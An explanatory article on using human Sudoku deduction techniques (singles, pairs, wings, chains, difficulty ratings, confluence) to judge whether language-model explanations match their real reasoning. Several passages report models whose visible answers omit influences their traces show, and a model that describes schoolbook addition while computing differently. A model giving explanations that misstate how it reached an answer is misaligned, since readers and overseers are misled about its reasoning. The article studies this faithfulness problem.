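# Using human puzzle-solving techniques to check whether AI explanations match the real steps

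## Sudoku deductions, model explanations, and what it means for them to match

Sudoku is a number puzzle in which the solver fills a partly completed 9×9 grid so that every row, every column and each of the nine 3×3 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 exactly once. The starting digits are called givens, and a proper puzzle has exactly one solution. Dell Magazines published the earliest known modern examples in 1979 as Number Place, the Japanese publisher Nikoli gave the puzzle its present name, and newspapers outside Japan took it up from 2004. Solving it requires no arithmetic, only deductions about where each digit can go. Players have named many of these deductions and ranked them by difficulty.

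Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also solve Sudoku puzzles and explain their solutions when asked. An explanation may be correct in every line and still have little to do with how the model found the answer. The players' named deductions might serve as a check, because they show what a solver could have done at each point. How well they do so depends on what the explanation is supposed to match.

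### Candidates and singles on a small grid

A 4×4 puzzle is enough to show the basic moves. It uses the digits 1 to 4 and four 2×2 boxes, and otherwise follows the usual Sudoku rules. The notation r2c3 means the cell in row 2, column 3. In the grid below, the four givens are in bold, and each empty cell shows its candidates in braces, which are the digits the solver has not yet ruled out.

| | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |
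|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | **1** | {2, 4} | {3} | {3, 4} |
| r2 | {3, 4} | {4} | {1, 3} | **2** |
| r3 | {2} | {1, 2} | **4** | {1, 3} |
| r4 | {2, 4} | **3** | {1, 2} | {1} |

The cell r1c3 must be 3, because row 1 already has a 1, column 3 has a 4, and the top-right box has a 2. Players call a cell with only one candidate left a naked single. The cells r2c2, r3c1 and r4c4 are also naked singles.

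The cell r2c3 still has two candidates, so they don't determine its digit on their own. But row 2 must contain a 1. It cannot go in r2c1 or r2c2, because both share a box with the 1 at r1c1, and r2c4 already holds a 2, so the 1 must go in r2c3. This is called a hidden single, which is a digit with only one possible cell left in some row, column or box. On this grid, every empty cell that is not a naked single at the start is a hidden single.

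After placing a digit, the solver removes it from the candidates of the other cells in the same row, column and box, which often creates new singles. For example, placing the 3 in r1c3 removes 3 from r2c3 and leaves 1 as a naked single there, so a solver can justify the same 1 in two ways. A solver can solve this whole grid with naked singles alone or with hidden singles alone. Harder puzzles require other techniques. A technique is any named pattern of deduction that places a digit or removes candidates.

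### How a model comes to write a trace and an explanation

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing each token from the text before it. Reasoning models, which developers train for hard problems, typically produce a reasoning trace while working on the problem, then an answer. The answer may come with a written explanation, which is the account of the solution that the model gives to the user.

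*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one such model. The team gave a text-predicting model a template that asked for reasoning in one marked-off block and an answer in another. Training rewarded correct final answers and adherence to the format, and put no constraint on the reasoning itself. The model's average score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer and came to include checks and alternative approaches that nobody had explicitly taught it. They were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For a successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the team added thousands of examples of conversational, human-style reasoning, trained for consistent language, and finished by training it for helpfulness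 and harmlessness.

Training of this kind can reward a meandering trace as long as the final answer is right, but users prefer a tidier explanation. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025), a paper on scoring model reasoning, describes the resulting contrast. In a trace, a model may assume a wrong value, detect the inconsistency and go back, or leave a speculation unresolved, whereas its final response usually presents one fluent line of argument. On the small grid, a model might try 3 in r2c3, find that r1c3 then has no candidate left, and withdraw the 3. This is search, which means trying a digit, following its consequences, and withdrawing it if they contradict each other. The written explanation might nonetheless present the 1 in r2c3 as a hidden single. Both texts would be correct about the grid, but they would describe different ways of reaching the 1.

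Outsiders often cannot compare a model's full reasoning trace with its explanation. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, users of Claude models never receive the raw trace and get at most a summary written by a different model. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models' reasoning tokens are not visible through its programming interface. Researchers who want to make this comparison therefore tend to need open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

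Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the reasoning traces and visible answers of 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to, the trace contained words referring to the hint but the visible answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The first figure ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. These figures are rough because Young searched for keywords, which are more likely to appear in a long trace than in a short answer. Still, they make it hard to assume that a model's visible answer will mention the influences that its trace mentions.

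The trace may also leave out the work that produced the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports on 697 traces that ended in a wrong number on a counting task. In 434 of them, a reader could not derive the number from the visible reasoning. Some of these traces described the task without doing any arithmetic, and others confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began. Part of this may be because some providers return a paraphrase of a hidden trace, and the 434 cases cover only wrong answers. Still, an explanation could match the trace perfectly while both misreport how the answer arose, so comparing them does not show whether the trace matches the model's computation.

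### Valid, human-like and faithful

An explanation is valid if every step follows from the grid and the rules and it reaches the answer. A reader can check this without knowing who or what wrote the explanation. An explanation is human-like if it resembles a solution a person would give, and faithful if it describes the computation that produced the model's answer.

Research on explanations usually distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an interpretation "faithful" if it accurately represents a model's reasoning process and "plausible" if it convinces people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) broadens plausibility to cover both persuading people and agreeing with human reasoning. For puzzles, it seems better to treat persuasion and agreement with human reasoning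 separately, because an explanation can persuade a reader who does not follow it, whereas researchers can check its resemblance to human solving against what solvers actually do.

Addition gives a clear example of an explanation that is valid but not faithful. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation is valid, and a person would give the same one, but it doesn't describe the pathways the researchers found. They caution that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, so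 their account is incomplete, but it is detailed enough to show the mismatch.

Anthropic's researchers suggest one reason is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic directly. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue more generally that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process ran. On this view, an explanation can be faithful, but nothing guarantees it. The Anthropic team did find a faithful explanation when Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64. The intermediate step in its written reasoning, the square root of 64, also appeared inside the network.

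A crude program could give an explanation that is faithful but not valid. Suppose it works through the 4×4 grid from left to right and top to bottom, putting the smallest digit not yet present in the row or column in each empty cell and ignoring the boxes. At r1c2 it prints: "I put 2 here because 2 is the smallest digit missing from both the row and the column." This reports the computation exactly, but it fails as Sudoku reasoning because it doesn't exclude the 4. The 2 happens to be correct, and so are the program's next three digits. Then it puts a 1 in r2c2, in the same box as the 1 at r1c1. A reader who took the printed reason at face value could have predicted that failure.

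Proofs from automatic solvers can also be correct in every step without resembling human reasoning. Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* that these proofs tend to be overwhelmingly detailed and to refer to an encoding of the puzzle that a reader can hardly relate to the grid.

Of the three properties, faithfulness is the hardest to establish. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies what it explains. They also warn against relying on human judges or human-made answer keys. Judges cannot tell whether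 an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Answer keys reflect what people think the model *should* have done. A list of Sudoku techniques is such a key, so agreement with it is, at least to begin with, evidence that an explanation is human-like.

### Three readings of "the steps that were needed"

The question of whether an explanation contains the needed steps could mean three things. The 1 in r2c3 is a convenient test case.

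The question may be about logic. The givens and the rules force that 1, but more than one route leads to it. The hidden single uses two givens, the 1 at r1c1 and the 2 at r2c4. The naked single also uses the 4 at r3c3, and requires placing the 3 in r1c3 first. Mathematical proofs or solver programs can determine what every route must have in common, without reference to any person or model.

The question may instead be about which deductions people notice. Someone who scans the grid for one digit at a time will probably find the hidden single, and someone who pencils candidates into every cell will probably see the naked singles. Beginners and experts may well differ too. The evidence has to come from how long solvers take, which cells they fill first, and what they say while working, because a proof that a deduction exists does not show that anybody would notice it.

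In the remaining sense, an explanation matches if it describes the steps the model actually took. The model may have used the hidden single, or search, or some mixture of partial computations that players have no name for, as in the addition example. To find out, researchers have to study the model itself, for instance by altering its trace to see whether the answer changes, or by examining the network's internal activity. Timing records from human players are not direct evidence of the model's steps. Neither is an expert's opinion that an explanation reads well, although that opinion is good evidence of whether the explanation is valid and human-like.

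### Why people want such a check, and why a puzzle suits it

Explanations matter most to readers who cannot check the answer themselves. But several studies reviewed in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI system's output whether or not it is correct. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which users who saw one response at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones.

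Explanations can still be useful. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They answered 72.5% correctly when they saw a language model's explanation, 55.5% when they saw explanations by experts, and 48.5% when they saw only the AI's prediction. But even with the model's explanations, participants recovered from fewer than half of the AI's wrong predictions.

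Better performance would not show that the explanations were faithful, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better with the system, even though the highlights do not reflect how it decides. If an explanation is faithful, a flaw in the stated reasoning is also a flaw in the process that produced the answer, so a reader can expect it to cause errors on other questions too, as with the program that ignored the boxes.

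Sudoku is useful for checking whether a model's explanation matches its real steps because the rules are fixed and each puzzle has only one answer. Maiya and colleagues, who studied explanations of 6×6 puzzles, chose Sudoku because it requires consistent reasoning over several steps and mistakes harm nobody. In many other tasks, people disagree about the answer itself. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where readers with different backgrounds may label the same text differently and explain their labels differently.

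A program can also check claims about the grid one by one. To test whether a cell must hold a certain digit, a solver can forbid that digit there and look for a way to complete the grid. If none exists, the digit is forced. A checker can test the stated reason separately from the conclusion. Suppose a model writes that r2c3 cannot be 3 because row 2 already contains a 3. The conclusion is true, but the reason is false because row 2 contains only a 2 at the start. A few lines of code would catch the error.

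## How players and programs rank deduction techniques

A solver program can confirm that a digit must go in a cell, but it can't confirm that a person would have noticed why. To judge that, a researcher needs to know which reasons people use, and Sudoku players have been compiling lists of these for about twenty years. Sudopedia's *Solving technique* attributes the number of known techniques to the large community that shares discoveries on Sudoku forums. Most lists cover roughly the same patterns but order them differently.

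Most techniques beyond the singles remove candidates until a single appears, rather than placing a digit. In the examples below, a unit is any row, column or box. Two cells see each other if they share a unit, which means they cannot hold the same digit.

### Locked candidates, pairs and triples

Locked candidates use the overlap between a box and a line. Suppose r1c1 and r1c2 are the only cells in the top-left box that can hold a 5. One of them must hold it, so the solver can remove 5 from the rest of row 1, r1c4 to r1c9. Players call this pointing. Claiming is the reverse. If r1c1 and r1c2 are the only cells in *row 1* that can hold a 5, the box's 5 must be in one of them, and the solver can remove 5 from the box's six cells in rows 2 and 3.

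A naked pair is two cells in a unit with the same two candidates and no others, such as r1c1 {2, 7} and r1c5 {2, 7}. These cells must hold the 2 and the 7 of row 1, so the solver can remove both digits from the rest of the row. In a hidden pair, the two cells have other candidates, say r1c1 {2, 4, 7} and r1c5 {2, 7, 9}, but no other cell in the row can hold a 2 or a 7. The 2 and the 7 must fill these two cells, so the solver can remove the 4 and the 9 from them.

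Triples work the same way with three cells and three digits. Cells with the candidates {2, 7}, {7, 9} and {2, 9} form a naked triple even though none of them has all three candidates. A hidden triple is three digits that fit only in the same three cells of a unit, so a solver can remove every other candidate from those cells.

Brouwer (2006), in *Sudoku Puzzles and How to Solve Them*, derives all of these from one principle: each unit pairs nine cells with nine digits, one to one. If *n* digits fit only in *n* cells, they fill those cells, and if *n* cells accept only *n* digits, those digits can go nowhere else in the unit. Naked and hidden sets therefore often occur together. Suppose row 1 has five empty cells, two of which accept only 2 and 7. The row's other three missing digits then fit only in the other three cells, which makes them a hidden triple. Both descriptions remove the same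 2s and 7s, yet Sudoku of the Day's *Puzzle Difficulty Ratings* lists 750 points for a puzzle's first naked pair and 2,400 for its first hidden triple.

### X-wings, XY-wings and unique rectangles

An X-wing uses the positions of one digit in two lines. Suppose the 7 of row 2 can only go in r2c3 or r2c8, and the 7 of row 6 only in r6c3 or r6c8. The two 7s cannot share a column, so one is in column 3 and the other in column 8. The solver can therefore remove 7 from every other cell in those columns. A swordfish does the same with three rows and three columns. In Brouwer's example, the only places for 7 in columns 2, 5 and 6 are in rows 1, 6 and 7, so 7 cannot appear anywhere else in those rows.

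An XY-wing, or Y-wing, uses three cells with two candidates each. For example, r1c1 could have the candidates {1, 2}, r1c7 {1, 3} and r5c1 {2, 3}. If r1c1 is 1, r1c7 must be 3. If r1c1 is 2, r5c1 must be 3. Either way, r5c7 can't be 3, because it shares a column with r1c7 and a row with r5c1. In the related XYZ-wing, the first cell also has 3 as a candidate, so 3 can be eliminated only from cells that share a row, column or box with each of the three cells.

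Unique rectangles rely on the extra assumption that the puzzle is proper, meaning it has only one solution. Suppose the candidates are {4, 9} in r1c1, r1c5 and r2c1, and {4, 6, 9} in r2c5. These cells lie in two rows, two columns and two boxes. If r2c5 were 4 or 9, the rectangle would have 4s in one pair of opposite corners and 9s in the other. Swapping the 4s with the 9s would then give a second solution, so r2c5 must be 6.

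The unique rectangle is the only technique described here that relies on the puzzle having one solution. On a faulty puzzle with two solutions, it could rule out a digit that appears in one of them, which an X-wing would never do. This matters for judging explanations because a unique rectangle step follows from the grid and the rules only if uniqueness counts as a rule. In GMPuzzles' *Ask Dr. Sudoku #12*, the puzzle publisher and competitive solver Thomas Snyder calls such steps "meta-logical" and leaves them out when asking whether logic can solve a puzzle. *The hidden logic of Sudoku*, a book by the French researcher Denis Berthier, also presents rules that don't assume uniqueness.

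### Chains of implications

Chains link statements of the form "this cell is 1" and "this cell is not 1". Brouwer lists three basic links. If a cell holds a digit, no other cell in the same unit can hold that digit. If a cell has only two candidates, ruling out one forces the other. If a unit has only two places left for a digit, ruling out one place forces the digit into the other.

One of Brouwer's examples shows that r8c2 is not 1:

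1. Suppose r8c2 is 1. Then r6c2, in the same column, is not 1.
2. Row 6 has only one other place for a 1, so r6c9 is 1.
3. Then r4c7, in the same box as r6c9, is not 1.
4. Column 7 has only one other place for a 1, so r8c7 is 1.
5. But r8c7 is in the same row as r8c2, so r8c2 is not 1.

Assuming that r8c2 is 1 leads to the conclusion that it is not 1, so the solver can remove 1 from that cell. The argument is sound because each step is sound, and this would still be true if it had fifty steps.

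A forcing chain usually starts from a set of alternatives, one of which must be true, such as all the candidates of a cell or all the places for a digit in a unit. The solver follows the consequences of each alternative, and anything they all imply must be true. An XY-wing is a very short forcing chain that starts from the two candidates of its first cell. Sudoku Helper's *Strategies* treats the XY-wing and the X-wing as special cases of chains, so the techniques at the top of the ranking include some of those ranked below them.

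Because techniques overlap, one deduction can have several names. According to *Configuring the Solver*, part of the manual for Bernhard Hobiger's Sudoku program HoDoKu, the pattern that players call a skyscraper is also a turbot fish and an X-chain. HoDoKu reports whichever name comes first in its list, so if the user moves turbot fish above skyscraper, skyscrapers disappear from its solutions. Two explanations could therefore use different names for the same deduction, and comparing only the names would count them as different.

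### How programs turn a list into a rating

Brouwer notes that a program can solve a puzzle by search in a few microseconds on ordinary hardware. Solvers that imitate people tend to be a thousand to a million times slower. Programmers write them to judge how hard a puzzle is or to give hints.

Most of them work as HoDoKu does. The program tries the techniques on its list in order, makes the first deduction it finds, and starts again from the top. It never uses a hard technique while an easier one is available, and Hobiger notes that it therefore seldom finds the shortest solution. A person who spots a swordfish would probably use it at once, even if there were a hidden single elsewhere, so the program's recorded solving path is more methodical than most people's.

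Programs differ in how they turn a solving path into a difficulty rating. Sudoku Explainer, which Nicolas Juillerat wrote in the mid-2000s, reports the score of the hardest technique it had to use. *Incremental Inference on Higher-Order Probabilistic Graphical Models Applied to Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2022) reports that the program has 96 rules in order of complexity and that collectors of very hard puzzles widely accept its rating. The paper also reports that Berthier found the rating agrees closely with ratings based purely on logic, but can change when a puzzle is rearranged in a way that leaves its logic intact, such as by swapping rows 1 and 2. This is presumably because the program uses the first suitable pattern it finds.

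HoDoKu's *Creating Sudokus* explains that the program gives every technique a score and one of five levels: Easy, Medium, Hard, Unfair or Extreme. It then adds up the scores of all the steps in a puzzle. The hardest step sets the puzzle's minimum level, and a large enough total raises it. A Medium puzzle that needs only singles, locked candidates, pairs and triples normally totals about 600 to 1,200. A single alternating inference chain, which HoDoKu rates Unfair by default, makes the whole puzzle at least Unfair. Users can change every score and level, so Hobiger says the result can't be an absolute measure of difficulty.

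Andrew Stuart's website SudokuWiki also adds up steps but weights each one by how crowded the grid is. Stuart introduced this scheme in October 2025 and described it in SudokuWiki's *Grading Puzzles* (2025). If *C* is the number of candidates left on the grid, the weight of a step is

F = 20 × C / 727

and the program multiplies it by the technique's points. (A 9×9 grid has 729 candidate slots, not 727, but the difference is negligible.) In Stuart's sample puzzle, the weight falls from 6.0 near the start, with 219 candidates left, to 0.2 at the end, with 8. A step with naked singles has a multiplier of 1 and a step with hidden singles a multiplier of 2, however many singles the program finds in that step. An early step with hidden singles therefore adds about 12 to the total, and a late one less than 1. The published rating is twice the base-5 logarithm of the total:

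rating = 2 × log₅(total)

Doubling the total raises the rating by about 0.86. Ratings from 5 up to 7 count as Tough, from 7 up to 9 as Diabolical, and 9 or above as Extreme.

Hardest-step and summed ratings can put the same two puzzles in opposite orders. The costs that Sudoku of the Day publishes are convenient for showing this. The site charges less for later uses of the harder techniques, on the theory that the first use is usually the hardest. Its costs for most of the techniques described so far, plus quads, which extend pairs and triples to four cells, are:

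| Technique | First use | Each later use |
|---|---|---|
| Naked single | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden single | 100 | 100 |
| Pointing | 350 | 200 |
| Naked pair | 750 | 500 |
| Hidden pair | 1,500 | 1,200 |
| Naked triple | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Hidden triple | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| X-wing | 2,800 | 1,600 |
| Forcing chain | 4,200 | 2,100 |
| Naked quad | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Hidden quad | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Swordfish | 8,000 | 6,000 |

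Suppose two puzzles need the same number of singles, but one also needs an X-wing and the other ten naked pairs. The first is harder if puzzles are rated by their hardest step, but the second is harder if they are rated by total points, because the X-wing scores 2,800 and the ten naked pairs score 5,250 (750 for the first and 500 for each of the other nine). The library sudokutools computes both ratings from the same list of steps. For comparing explanations, the hardest step shows which techniques a solver must know, and the total more closely reflects how much work the puzzle takes.

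Neither number means much without the name of the program that produced it. In September 2026, a SudokuWiki reader pointed out that the site's new ratings look just like Explainer ratings, with a similar range and one decimal place, and that people were already posting ratings from one as ratings from the other.

### Where the rankings disagree

The programs rank even the first two techniques differently. The scores usually quoted for Sudoku Explainer are 1.2 for a hidden single in a box and 2.3 for a naked single, which makes the hidden single clearly easier. SudokuWiki reverses the order and gives the naked single half the score of the hidden single. Sudoku of the Day gives both the same score.

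HoDoKu's *Singles* gives a convincing reason for this. On paper, a solver can find a hidden single by picking a digit and scanning the rows and columns that already contain it, but finding a naked single means counting the different digits already in a cell's row, column and box. On a screen that displays all the candidates, a naked single is easy to spot because it is the only digit in its cell, while a hidden single sits among many other small digits. Brouwer likewise tells puzzle graders in CWI's *The easiest methods* that naked singles are easy only when the candidates are already pencilled in. The order therefore depends on whether the solver can see the candidates. A language model usually receives the grid as text and may or may not write out the candidates, so it isn't obvious which order, if either, should apply to it.

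Among the harder techniques, sources differ on the order of swordfish and chains. Sudoku of the Day gives a swordfish almost twice the difficulty score of a forcing chain. HoDoKu's manual lists the swordfish, but no forcing chains, among the techniques that forum users apply to reduce a puzzle "to the point where the fun begins". Snyder will print puzzles that need a swordfish but not puzzles that need anything beyond a Y-wing.

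The rankings also change over time. According to Softpedia's *What's new in Sudoku Explainer 1.2.1* (2010), that version swapped the scores of the XY-wing and the XYZ-wing and added 0.2 or 0.4 to the ratings of puzzles that need certain chains nested inside other chains. SudokuWiki's *What's New* records that Stuart moved several of the early techniques in December 2025, after others persuaded him that his order did not suit people working with pen and paper and that pointing pairs, for instance, should come before hidden triples. One reader told him that hidden quads and XYZ-wings were trivial to find and much easier than a swordfish, while a colouring technique on his list was virtually impossible on paper. Another reader, who regularly solved puzzles with scores in the 400s, got stuck on one that scored 343 under the old scheme but 10.7, well into the Extreme grade, under the new one.

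These numbers come mostly from the judgement of the people who wrote the programs. In *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles*, Pelánek (2014) found that the rating algorithms of the time relied mainly on personal experience and ad hoc tuning. Several researchers had tested their ratings against newspaper labels, but Pelánek considers that not very meaningful because programs had produced nearly all of those labels too. The labels also vary between publishers. In *Project Patti*, Eisenkolb-Vaithyanathan (2025) compared them across five websites to find out why a person may solve one site's "diabolical" puzzles and fail at another's "easy" ones.

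Dode and Shinkai (2011), in *Difficulty Levels of SUDOKU*, examined more than 1,600 puzzles to decide the order in which to apply the techniques. Berthier orders rules by their logical complexity. Both approaches are more systematic than one programmer's intuition, but neither is based on observing people solve puzzles. Pelánek tested a separate question, how well such ratings predict solving times, using records from hundreds of solvers.

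For checking explanations, the ladder is therefore more reliable as a list of techniques than as a measure of difficulty. Disagreement about how hard a swordfish is doesn't affect its definition or whether a given one is correct. But a researcher who claims that a model used a harder technique than necessary needs to specify the ranking, and should check whether the claim holds under other rankings.

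### Where deduction shades into search

Brouwer calls trial and error "taboo" among solvers. On very hard puzzles it is the fastest method for both people and computers, but it requires no thought and spoils the fun. Yet the chain that removed the 1 from r8c2 began by assuming the 1 was there. A solver who found that chain by trying the 1 and reaching a contradiction was searching.

Snyder accepts that most indirect proofs are trial and error. He counts a puzzle as solvable by logic if he can solve it in ink, working out each deduction in his head. Simple colouring, which follows one digit through a chain of two-way choices, mostly fails this test because he sees it as holding two guesses in mind at once.

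Readers of Snyder's post objected. One said that solvers can see colouring patterns without writing down any candidates, and that colleagues with mathematics PhDs had found the idea surprisingly intuitive. Another pointed out that Snyder was among the best solvers in the world, so others may need paper for what he can do in his head. That objection seems right if the ink test is treated as a general definition, but Snyder claims only that it suits his own puzzles and readers.

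Stuart separates deduction from trial and error at a different point. His solver includes forcing chains that follow every candidate of a cell, but he dismissed a general solving method that newspapers had publicised, arguing in SudokuWiki's *Crook's Algorithm* that it was essentially trial and error.

Berthier (2013), in *From Constraints to Resolution Rules, Part II*, proves that a restricted form of trial and error solves the same puzzles as a family of chain patterns he calls braids. In this procedure, the solver tries a candidate, follows its consequences and deletes it if they lead to a contradiction. Otherwise the solver takes the digit back, even if it happened to work. So the dispute is about how the solver found the chain, not about which puzzles a solver can finish or whether the conclusions follow. A written explanation that contains a long chain looks the same whether its author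 spotted the pattern or tried digits until one failed, so the names of the hardest techniques are the least informative about how the solver worked.

A little search can also replace most of the ranked techniques. Henz and Truong's *SUDOKUSAT* discusses an earlier experiment on 24,260 puzzles with only 17 givens. A method that amounts to applying singles repeatedly solved about half of them. A second method solved them all without pairs, wings or fish. It tried one candidate at a time, followed only the resulting singles, and deleted the candidate if they led to a contradiction. This method failed on AI Escargot, a 2006 puzzle that version 1.1 of Sudoku Explainer also couldn't solve, and on 20 later, harder puzzles.

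No list of named techniques is complete. SudokuWiki's *Sudoku Solver Version History* shows that hidden triples and Y-wings were added in late 2005, and Stuart was still adding new patterns in 2025. Snyder estimated that about 0.5% of randomly generated puzzles with no superfluous givens could not be solved with the techniques on SudokuWiki's list, excluding the uniqueness steps. He thought that only about 90% of such puzzles, or fewer, were fair to a human solver. On those figures, nearly a tenth of such puzzles can be solved with named techniques, but in ways people would not practically find.

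There is also a theoretical obstacle. Eppstein (2012), in *Solving Single-digit Sudoku Subproblems*, studied Nishio, a technique that tests whether placing a digit in a cell leaves room for all the other copies of that digit. Eppstein proved that single-digit deduction is NP-hard on *n*×*n* grids, so no known method stays efficient as the grid grows. Berthier (2012), in *Pattern-Based Constraint Satisfaction and Logic Puzzles*, doubts that complete lists would be worth having anyway, questioning whether anyone would be interested in a purely logical solution, "with all the complex and boring steps", to puzzles that need more than two levels of trial and error.

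### Rankings for other puzzles

Snyder thinks Sudoku has the deepest set of known techniques of any puzzle. SudokuWiki also grades close relatives such as Killer Sudoku and KenKen, which add arithmetic clues, but those rankings are less settled. In February 2025, Stuart added a parity rule for KenKen that was so effective he expected to have to discard his stock of daily puzzles and start again. In October 2026, two regular players told him that his easy and moderate Killer puzzles were usually harder than the tough and diabolical ones.

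Abdeldayem (2026) wrote a solver that formalises a set of human techniques for Kakuro, a puzzle in which digits must add up to given sums. Berthier's book extends its chain rules to Kakuro, Futoshiki and the path-finding puzzles Numbrix and Hidato. But chain rules that work in any puzzle don't provide a technique ranking that players have debated for years.

This is partly because fewer people have worked on these puzzles and partly because their rules are harder to turn into patterns. Pelánek found human techniques fairly easy to formalise for Sudoku, but thinks this can be quite difficult even for Nurikabe, a fairly simple puzzle about shading cells. In nonograms, where clues give the lengths of runs of filled cells, many deductions come from comparing a line's clue with what is already known about that line, so there may be fewer techniques to name.

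The program Demystify, which Espasa et al. describe, doesn't need a list of techniques. It starts from a formal statement of a puzzle's rules and looks for small sets of constraints that together force a deduction. It can explain steps in Sudoku, Futoshiki and Star Battle this way without being given players' names for them.

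## What logic says about which steps a puzzle needs

Two people can solve the same Sudoku with the same techniques but write down different steps. One might start with the top row and the other with the 7s, and their grids may differ until the end. But if their techniques meet a simple condition, they will either both finish or both get stuck at the same partly filled grid. This means some explanations of a solution must be wrong or incomplete, regardless of who wrote them or how the writer found the answer.

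### Why two solvers get stuck in the same place

For this argument, a grid is the set of its remaining candidates, at most 729. A technique is an operation that removes some of them, or none if its pattern is absent. Placing a digit counts as removing the other candidates from its cell. *From Constraints to Resolution Rules, Part I* (Berthier, 2013) defines a candidate precisely in logical terms and calls a set of resolution rules a resolution theory.

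The condition is that each technique is monotone, meaning that removing candidates beforehand never leaves in place a candidate that the technique would otherwise have removed. The hidden single is monotone. If r5c3 is the only place for a 5 in row 5, the technique removes the other candidates from r5c3. Removing more candidates first cannot create a second place for the 5, so the technique still applies.

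Suppose Ana and Ben start from the same grid with the same monotone techniques, and each continues until none of the techniques removes anything more. They must stop eventually, because every useful step removes at least one of the 729 candidates. Their final grids are the same, for the following reason:

1. At the start, Ben's grid contains every candidate in Ana's final grid, since she got there only by removing candidates.
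2. Suppose this is still true at some later point, and Ben applies a technique. On Ana's final grid, that technique removes nothing. Ben's grid has the same candidates and perhaps some others, so by monotonicity the technique cannot remove any candidate that Ana still has.
3. Ben therefore never removes a candidate in Ana's final grid. By the same argument, Ana never removes a candidate in Ben's, so the two grids are identical.

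This is a special case of a theorem about constraint propagation, a family of methods that repeatedly narrow the possible values of each unknown. Apt, in *The Rough Guide to Constraint Propagation*, proves that if there are finitely many possible states, and every operation is monotone and only narrows the values, then applying the operations in any order leads to the same final state. *The Essence of Constraint Propagation* has a similar result that also covers domains such as the real numbers. In those domains the process may never finish, and the order has to be fair, meaning that every operation keeps being applied.

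When techniques are ranked from easiest to hardest, those up to any given point in the ranking always lead to the same final grid, whether solved or not. A puzzle's required level, the lowest point at which the techniques solve it, therefore depends only on the puzzle and the ranking. It is also the level of the hardest step taken by any program that always uses the easiest available technique, because such a program uses a harder technique only when no easier one applies.

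The solving path can vary, and so can anything that depends on it, such as the number of steps or their total score. Two programs that try singles before naked pairs but scan for pairs in a different order may choose different pairs. One may happen to start with the pair that makes the rest of the grid solvable, while the other uses three unhelpful pairs first.

The theorem also applies to Sudoku Explainer, whose rating of a puzzle can change when someone swaps two rows. Swapping rows changes only the order in which the program comes across patterns. If all its rules were monotone and it always found the easiest one available, its hardest step would stay the same, so at least one of these conditions must fail.

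### Techniques that depend on the order

Unique rectangles are not monotone. In the rectangle described earlier, with {4, 9} in r1c1, r1c5 and r2c1 and {4, 6, 9} in r2c5, the technique places a 6 in r2c5. If another deduction first removes the 4 from r1c1, that cell becomes 9, r1c5 and r2c1 become 4, and r2c5 keeps both 6 and 9. The grid has fewer candidates than before, but the pattern has disappeared. (The uniqueness argument would still rule out the 9, because none of the four cells is a given, but a program that looks for the usual pattern won't find it.)

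A program can also make a monotone technique depend on the order of steps by matching its pattern too literally. Suppose a program recognises a naked triple only if all three cells have the candidates {2, 7, 9}. If other deductions first reduce the cells to {2, 7}, {7, 9} and {2, 9}, it will miss the triple. Unless another technique on its list covers the case, it may get stuck on a puzzle it could have solved in a different order. The program should instead check that the three cells have no candidates *outside* {2, 7, 9}, since removing candidates can't make that condition false.

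When a technique no longer applies, other techniques sometimes make up for it. If a program requires the two cells of a naked pair to have identical candidates, and one cell shrinks from {2, 7} to {7}, the cells no longer count as a pair, but naked singles will remove the same candidates. The relevant property is what Berthier calls confluence, which means that any two solving paths using the same rules can be continued until they reach the same grid.

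Berthier proves confluence for braids, the chain patterns that solve the same puzzles as a restricted form of trial and error. The proof shows that if a braid can remove a candidate now, a braid of the same length or shorter can still remove it after any other step, with the help of singles if necessary. Berthier's 2012 book extends the result to pairs, triples and quads. The proof doesn't carry over to whips, a simpler kind of chain in which each link must connect to the one just before it. If another step removes a candidate from the middle of a whip, its replacement may connect only to a link further back, which only braids allow.

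The restricted trial and error is monotone, because if trying a digit and following the resulting singles leads to a contradiction, it will still do so when the grid has fewer candidates. This method can therefore be placed at the top of a technique ranking like any other technique, and few puzzles need anything beyond it. Berthier generated a million random puzzles with no superfluous givens, and the method solved all of them.

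### One digit and several explanations

In the row below, the digits 1, 3, 4 and 6 are already in place, and 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9 are missing.

| r5c1 | r5c2 | r5c3 | r5c4 | r5c5 | r5c6 | r5c7 | r5c8 | r5c9 |
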